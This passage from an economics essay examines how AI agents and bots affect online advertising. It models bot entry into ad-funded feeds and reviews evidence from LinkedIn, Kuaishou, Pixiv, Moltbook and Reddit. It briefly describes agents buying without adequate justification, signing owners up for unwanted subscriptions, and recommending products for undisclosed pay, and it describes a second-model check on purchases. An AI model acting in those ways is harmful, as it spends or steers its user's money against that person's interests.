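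A careless agent might buy the shoes anyway. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) tests a safeguard against this. A second, cheaper model reads only the shopper's concern and the product information, not the instruction to buy. If the information isn't good enough to justify the purchase, the agent can at most ask the shopper to confirm. Here the runner looks at the shoes, decides that they will fit and approves the $90 payment, of which $30 is the company's profit before advertising.

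The table shows what the company makes from this click, and from others that could reach the same page.

| Who clicked on the ad | Charge for the click | Profit on the sale | Left for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| The runner in person, who buys | $1 | $30 | $29 |
| An agent that Google recognises, which buys | $0 | $30 | $30 |
| An agent that Google takes for a person, which buys | $1 | $30 | $29 |
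| An agent that Google takes for a person, which buys from a competitor | $1 | $0 | −$1 |
| A fraud bot that Google takes for a person | $1 | $0 | −$1 |

The last two rows look identical in the company's accounts, although the agent was a genuine chance to win a customer and the bot wasn't. The company can only judge these clicks in bulk, by how often they lead to a sale:

most a click is worth = profit per sale × share of clicks that lead to a sale.

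If a company makes $30 on each sale before advertising, and one click in 30 from a person leads to a sale, a click is worth up to $1. Agents can open many more pages than people before they choose. If they click on five times as many ads for each purchase, one click in 150 leads to a sale, and a click is worth up to 20 cents. When half the clicks come from each group and the company can't tell them apart, the average click is worth up to 60 cents, so the company bids too little for people and too much for agents.

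In all three cases, the company can spend at most $30 on clicks for each pair it sells. When agents click more, the same $30 has to cover more clicks. But until the company notices, it may keep paying $1 for clicks worth 20 cents, so agents can raise a platform's income for a while, as undetected fraud can.

An agent's view of an ad meant to be remembered is usually worth nothing to the advertiser. A shoe company that puts its name beside a news article hopes readers will think of it the next time they need shoes, but someone who sends an agent to read the article never sees the name.

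Agents could also change who collects the $30. A shoe company might pay the agent's owner to recommend its shoes instead of buying ads on the pages the agent visits. Meta is in a good position to sell both ads and recommendations, since it already writes and places ads and now operates the busiest agent. An EU proposal would require disclosure of such paid recommendations and includes fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover, according to Rijo's article on United.

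The money comes out of the runner's $90, whoever collects it. The agent has no income of its own, so if the runner buys one pair a year, showing the agent a thousand ads doesn't create a second sale. Agents might increase spending by making buying easier, or by signing people up for subscriptions they didn't want. But the runner sees the card statement and can cancel the subscription, return the shoes or stop using the agent.

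## Whether engagement-driven platforms converge on the loop

A shopping agent can spend its owner's money, but most other bots have none to spend. A platform that ranks posts by engagement and sells impressions may still count their views as human for a long time before anyone notices. The argument that such platforms converge on a closed loop is that this delay lets bots take over.

ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025) explains that a feed funded by ads earns more when people stay longer and see more ads, so its ranking system promotes whatever holds attention. Bots supply the same signals for roughly 12 cents per thousand views, and a loop can then form without anyone planning it. Posts that bots have pushed up the feed earn money, which pays for more posts and more bots, while creators who don't use bots rank lower until they buy them too. People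 find less that they like and some leave, so bots produce a larger share of the activity that the ranking system learns from.

Evidence from LinkedIn gives some support for the early steps. *AI Writing on Social Media Is Associated with Greater Engagement and Productivity* (Wu, Ng and colleagues, 2026) used a detector to score 995,629 public posts from 0 to 1 for how heavily AI had written or edited them. A post that scored 0.1 higher than the same user's other posts got 1.5% more reactions and comments. Users whose average score rose by at least 0.1 during the study gained 5.6% more engagement per post, while those whose score fell by as much lost 6.4%.

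AI itself may explain little of the engagement. Ten features of the posts, mainly greater length and fewer web links, accounted for 92% of the association between AI use and engagement, and a person could copy both of those without AI. Authors who turned to AI posted 10.7% more often, but authors who turned away from it also posted 4.5% more often. Wu and colleagues didn't assign anyone to use AI, so a busy spell at work could have caused both the AI use and the engagement. Some of the reactions may have come from bots.

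*The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* (2025), an experiment with 680 Americans, assigned AI tools such as suggested replies and feedback on drafts. The tools raised output and engagement, but readers sometimes thought less of the resulting content. The convergence argument depends on both effects, although the study doesn't show that a feed would then lose its readers.

### A model of bots entering a platform

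A small model shows where the argument holds and where it breaks. Its numbers are illustrative. People on a platform generate 100 million ad impressions a month, and these are worth $5 per thousand to advertisers because some of the viewers buy something. Advertisers know what share of impressions comes from bots but can't tell which ones. They therefore pay $500,000 in total, however many bots there are, and the price falls as bots arrive:

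price per thousand = $500,000 ÷ thousands of impressions.

Anyone can send bots and collect that price, and each thousand bot impressions costs the operator the same amount. Bots enter until the price has fallen to the cost. If the cost is $1, impressions grow to 500 million, of which 400 million, or 80%, come from bots. If it is 25 cents, they grow to 2 billion and the bot share reaches 95%. In general,

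bot share = 1 − (cost per thousand ÷ $5).

At a cost of $1, publishers with human audiences receive $100,000 instead of $500,000. The other $400,000 goes to bot operators, who spend all of it on servers and accounts, so fraud is no longer profitable. A platform that takes a fixed percentage of ad spending earns the same as before. Its commission keeps out some bots, because operators receive less than advertisers pay. With a commission of 45%, bots stop entering when the price reaches about $1.82, and their share is 64%.

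If a filter voids a share of bot impressions, so that nobody pays for them, bots stop entering once that share reaches 1 − (cost ÷ payment), as with bought views. At a cost of $1, a detection rate of 80% keeps them out entirely, but at 25 cents the rate must be 95%. The table shows what weaker filters achieve at a cost of $1, ignoring commission.

| Detection rate | Price per 1,000 paid impressions | Bot share of all impressions | Bot share of paid impressions | Income of publishers with human audiences |
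|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1 | 80% | 80% | $100,000 |
| 50% | $2 | 75% | 60% | $200,000 |
| 75% | $4 | 50% | 20% | $400,000 |
| 80% | $5 | 0% | 0% | $500,000 |

A filter that catches half the bots barely changes their share of traffic, though it doubles the honest publishers' income. Most of the fall in the bots' share comes as the filter goes from catching 75% of them to catching 80%. Real bots don't all cost the same, so the fall would be more gradual on a real platform, but the bots' share of traffic would still be a poor guide to how much a filter is achieving.

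The calculations so far assume that no people leave the platform. Suppose instead that human impressions fall by half a percent, or by one percent, for each percentage point of bots in the traffic. With no filter and a cost of $1, the results are as follows.

| Human impressions lost per point of bot share | Human impressions | Bot impressions | Bot share | Advertisers pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
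| None | 100 million | 400 million | 80% | $500,000 |
| 0.5% | 60 million | 240 million | 80% | $300,000 |
| 1% | 20 million | 80 million | 80% | $100,000 |

The bot share is the same in every row because it depends only on what a bot costs and what a human impression is worth. As the human audience shrinks, ad revenue falls, and the number of bots falls with it. If the last person left, advertisers would pay nothing, and bot operators would spend a dollar per thousand impressions and earn nothing. A platform can therefore become mostly automated, but its bots still depend on the ad revenue that human viewers bring in.

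The platform's incentive differs by row. If nobody leaves, its commission is the same with or without a bot filter, so it has little reason to build one. If human impressions fall by half a percent per point, a filter raises ad spending from $300,000 back to $500,000. Bots may drive people away by filling a feed with dull posts, but not by loading ads on empty web pages.

The model also assumes that advertisers know the bot share. If they don't, the price stays at $5 and bots keep arriving until budgets run out, or until an advertiser checks and leaves, as Uber did.

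### What happened to made-for-advertising sites

Made-for-advertising sites on the open web are a close precedent for the loop. Like bot operators, they profit by buying visitors for less than their ad impressions earn. Many of those visitors are real people, so the sites are evidence of how advertisers respond to cheap, nearly worthless impressions in general.

In 2023 the Association of National Advertisers (ANA) traced $123 million that 21 marketers had spent on 35.5 billion impressions on the open web. It found that only 36 cents of each dollar effectively reached a consumer. Fees took 29 cents, and the other 35 went on invalid traffic, ads that nobody could see or measure, and made-for-advertising sites. Those sites accounted for 15% of spending and 21% of impressions, according to *ANA Study Finds Over $20 Billion in Efficiency Gains Possible*, by the law firm Katten. The average campaign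 ran on more than 40,000 websites, so few marketers could have known where their ads were. ANA thought 5,000 would be enough.

These shares imply that a thousand impressions cost about $2.50 on made-for-advertising sites and $3.70 elsewhere. Advertisers were already paying a third less for the worse impressions, which is the kind of discount the model predicts. Nobody measured the resulting sales, so it's unclear whether the discount was large enough to make up for the lower quality.

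Advertisers went beyond discounting these sites and bought less from them. HispanicAd's *Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* reports that, largely for this reason, the share of spending that reached worthwhile impressions rose from 36% to 41% by early 2025. ANA's benchmark for the third quarter of 2025 puts the sites' share of spending at 0.39%, half that of the previous quarter. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because 45.6% of the money in the later one went to connected TV (ads on televisions that stream over the internet). Without connected TV, the sites' share is still only about 0.7%, roughly a twentieth of the 2023 figure.

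Much of the rest went to places where the buyer chooses the seller. In ANA's second-quarter benchmark, private marketplaces, which are auctions open only to invited buyers and selected publishers, accounted for nearly 88% of automated ad spending. In the model, advertisers can't tell good impressions from bad, so they pay less for all of them. Here they could see the site names and dropped the bad sites. Being dropped is a more serious threat than a lower price to a website that depends on advertising.

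The companies in these benchmarks take part by choice and track their spending unusually closely, yet their results vary widely. In the first quarter of 2026, ANA found that the better-performing advertisers turned 54.0% of their spending into worthwhile impressions and the weaker ones 32.1%. The weaker group did no better than the 2023 average, if the two measures are comparable. Less careful advertisers, inside and outside the benchmark, may still be paying for sites that others have dropped. Connected TV could also hide some fraud, since bots are hard to detect in impressions that can't be measured. The share of unmeasurable impressions in the benchmark fell from 28% to 9.2%.

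### How people and creators respond

The most informative field data on how people react to AI-generated posts come from *Scale over Preference* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of the Local Life channel on a Chinese video app with more than 400 million daily users. The research team includes staff of the video company Kuaishou. About 30% of the channel's uploads between June 2024 and May 2025 were AI videos.

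Viewers liked the AI videos less than similar human-made ones. They were 7.6 percentage points less likely to watch an AI video for longer than a set minimum, and 2.7 points less likely to finish it. Creators who adopted the AI tool followed the mass poster's strategy from the break-even calculation. They posted more, but in two months of data they averaged about as many total views as similar creators who had not adopted it.

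The ranking system put these creators at a disadvantage. The typical AI video got 59 fewer showings in its first month than its human-made match, and its run ended about two days sooner. When AI uploads increased, new AI videos got less exposure over the following days, while the average share of a video's viewers who watched it properly held steady. Shi and colleagues also found that a ranking method based on the whole audience's reactions held AI videos back more than one based on each viewer's own history.

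So the first step of the convergence argument, that ranking rewards machine-made posts, doesn't hold on this channel. But the ranking system could correct itself only because people skipped videos they disliked. Bots that watched AI videos to the end would train it in the opposite direction, much as YouTube's staff feared in 2013. Shi and colleagues did not separate bots from people. They also measured how people watched each video, so they would miss anyone who opened the app less often. The AI label covers only videos made with the platform's own tool.

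Creators seem to respond sooner than audiences. On 3 October 2022, Anlatan released NovelAI's image generator, which was unusually good at Japanese comic-book styles. The following month, AI pictures made up about 22% of new illustrations on the art site Pixiv but only 4% of comics, because the generator couldn't keep a character's face and clothes the same from panel to panel. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) found that illustrators who did not use AI cut their uploads by 10.1% relative to comic artists, and those who linked to paid work elsewhere cut theirs by 14.3%.

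Viewers saved fewer of each illustrator's pictures as favourites, and many illustrators find paying customers through favourites. The losses were largest in subjects where AI users had posted heavily, such as particular game or cartoon characters, and the most exposed illustrators spread their work over more subjects. If some illustrators switched to comics, the comparison would overstate the fall. Even so, a drop of a tenth in uploads is far from a collapse, and on Deezer the number of non-AI tracks has hardly changed as AI music has increased sharply.

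Human-made work fell much more steeply on an online image marketplace that the economists Goldberg and Lam studied. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, the total number of images for sale soared after AI images arrived, the number of human-made ones dropped dramatically, and buyers often preferred the AI images. Human creators lost ground there because paying human customers liked a rival product, so a market can fill up with machine-made content without moving any closer to the loop.

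Social media users are more divided about AI content. In a survey cited by EMARKETER's *As genAI content increases, TikTok adds filter for AI-weary users*, 31% of TikTok users said they would like a post less if AI had made it, and 24% said they would like it more. TikTok and Pinterest now let people filter out some AI content. Labels reduce engagement, according to Copenhagen Business School's *AI labels reduce social media engagement*, so mass posters have a reason to leave them off, even though EU rules have required them on certain kinds of AI content since 2 August 2026.

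None of this shows people leaving a platform in large numbers. An experiment on Facebook suggests that users tolerate a lot of ads. In *Social media advertising loads as prices*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,810 users to install a browser extension that hid 82% of the ads for some of them. Those users spent only 6% more time on the site. Dull posts may be harder to ignore than ads, since people come for the posts. But if people are nearly as patient with slop, a platform could let in a lot of it before its income fell.

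### Moltbook, a social network with bots as its users

Moltbook was automated from its opening in late January 2026. It is a Reddit-style forum where AI agents post, comment and vote while people watch. An owner installs a set of instructions on an agent, usually one running OpenClaw. Every 30 minutes the agent fetches a checklist from Moltbook's server and works through it, reading the feed and perhaps writing a comment or a post.

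*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that more than 150,000 agents registered on Moltbook within 72 hours. The site soon claimed 1.5 million agents, but the security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts controlled them, an average of 88 each. When agents appeared to found a religion and turn on humanity, Elon Musk called the site an early stage of "the singularity".

Li tried to work out how much of this the agents had done unprompted. An agent on a timer posts at regular intervals unless a person's orders interrupt it, so Li takes very irregular posting as a sign of human involvement. Of the 9,838 agents with enough posts to judge, 15.3% posted regularly and 54.8% very irregularly. None of the six most famous episodes began with a clearly independent agent.

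Irregular timing has another possible explanation. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) found in *Form Without Function* that 99 of the 100 busiest agents that were still active also posted irregularly, in bursts less than a second apart that no person could type, and they attribute this pattern to scripts. Li's 54.8% may therefore include people who ran crude bots as well as people who steered their agents. Four accounts wrote 32% of all comments in Li's data until the site, though built for bots, intervened and their share fell to 0.5%.

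Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from Moltbook over the first 40 days. About 60% of posts got no comments. First comments typically arrived within 55 seconds, and 97.3% of comments never got an upvote. The agents rarely upvoted because their checklist had a step for commenting but mentioned upvoting only as advice, which they mostly ignored. When the site redesigned the checklist in March, the number of daily posts halved. The number of comments on Moltbook reflected the checklist's instructions, so an advertiser could learn nothing from it about anyone's interest.

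Of the agents that had acted at least five times, 92.7% were inactive by the end of the 40 days, but the site stayed active. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (Lai, Woemmel and colleagues, 2026) reports 13.5 million posts and comments by 181,585 agents up to mid-June. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026), revised in October, reports more than 23 million from about 185,000 active agents. If the two counts are comparable, the total grew by more than two-thirds while the number of agents hardly changed.

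Lai and colleagues also measured how much each agent's posts varied in meaning, on a scale where two unrelated posts by different Reddit users are about 0.89 apart. Posts by the same Reddit user within a week averaged 0.79 apart, compared with 0.49 for posts by the same agent. The agents' figure fell by 0.013 a week over their first month. Topic and length also affect these distances, so they don't measure originality alone. About one agent in eight stayed both varied and distinctive. In interviews, the owners of such agents said they gave them unusual material and changed it when the posts became repetitive.

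Moltbook did not pay agents for taking part, and owners ran them on their own machines at their own expense. If each check of the site cost a cent in model fees, an agent that checked every 30 minutes would cost its owner about $14 a month. Most of the 11 owners whom Lai and colleagues interviewed had joined out of curiosity, and one cared mainly about karma, the site's score for popularity. Speculators bought a cryptocurrency tied to the site, and its price rose 1,800% at one point. On 10 March Meta agreed to buy Moltbook and bring its team into its AI division, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026). An analyst quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026) guessed that Meta wanted the technology for its advertising business, so that agents could find out which products are available.

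All of these payers earned their money elsewhere. Moltbook shows that a network can run on automated posts and readers for months, as long as someone outside it pays the bills.

### Making bots cost more or earn less

In the entry model, a platform can reduce its bot share by raising the cost of a bot impression or by lowering what the impression earns. Reddit raised the cost in July 2023, when it started charging for heavy use of its API. *Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem* (2026) found that posts by bots spiked just before the change, dropped to almost nothing just after it, partly recovered, and then declined through 2024 and 2025. The exception is AutoModerator, Reddit's own moderation bot, which is now about ten times as active as all the other bots combined. The real decline may be smaller, because covert bots can post through an ordinary browser and are much harder to count. Among the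 bots that researchers could recognise, though, the trend is away from convergence.

Subscriptions can also raise the cost of fake views. If an account costs $8 a month and can generate 20,000 paid views before the platform closes it, the fee adds 40 cents per thousand views. However, users respond more strongly to a price than to extra advertising, which Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues give as one reason most platforms run on ads. Subscriptions also don't remove the motive for fraud if the platform divides the fees according to plays, as music services do.

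*Proof of personhood* goes further. It is a credential showing that a distinct human is behind an account, ideally without revealing who. A passport check could provide one. World, a project Sam Altman co-founded, scans people's irises instead. Codes sent to phone numbers are a weak version of the same idea, and a fraudster can buy them for cents.

A person who signs up for a credential could rent it to a bot operator, so the credential doesn't prove that a person is watching. If the rent were $20 a year and the bot made 1,000 paid views a day, the rent would add about 5 cents per thousand views, which would deter hardly anyone. If the platform paid for at most 100 views a day per credential, the rent would add about 55 cents per thousand. Most of the protection comes from the limit, which also reduces what creators earn from heavy human users. Moltbook required a person to vouch for each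 agent by email and a post on X, but it set no effective limit on agents per person, so about 17,000 accounts came to control a claimed 1.5 million agents.

Paying by sale reduces what fraudsters can earn from fake traffic, though they can still steal the credit for real sales, as they did with Uber. It works for a shoe company, but less well for a car maker, whose customers may decide a year after seeing the ad, and it's no use to a government that wants people to remember a health warning. Publishers also risk going unpaid when the product is bad.

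### Open web, feeds and search

Some platforms can use these defences more easily than others. The open web fits the entry model best, because anyone can set up a website, join an ad exchange and get paid per impression without asking visitors to register. Proof of personhood is hard to apply when there are no accounts. But advertisers can easily stop buying space on a website, and the collapse in spending on made-for-advertising sites shows that the more attentive ones do.

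A social platform controls the accounts, the ranking and the payments, so it can make bots expensive to run. Its weakness is that its ranking system learns from engagement, so bots in a feed can change what people see as well as take advertisers' money. Bots on the open web mostly just take the money. An advertiser can drop a bad website but not individual bad accounts in a feed, so it has to rely on the platform to exclude them.

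In search, bot operators can earn money from clicks only on partner sites that share the revenue, because the search engine keeps the revenue from clicks on its own results page. The bigger change is that software now answers users' questions directly, which may reduce human visits to the websites the answers draw on.

Zhang and Cui (2026), in *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem*, tested this on Reddit. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, can draw on ordinary Reddit communities but not on those marked as unsafe for work, although normal search covers both. After the summaries arrived, daily comments in the ordinary communities rose by 12.0% relative to the others. Most of that gain disappeared for content based on personal experience after Google added AI Mode, which lets people continue a search as a conversation with the AI. On this evidence,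 the net effect on Reddit was roughly zero, but Reddit is one of the world's largest discussion sites, and a small website may fare worse.

Losing human visitors would raise the automated share of traffic even if no new bots came. If a page gets 100 human visits and 100 crawler visits a day, half of its traffic is automated. If AI answers cut the human visits to 50, two-thirds of its traffic would be automated and its ad income would halve.
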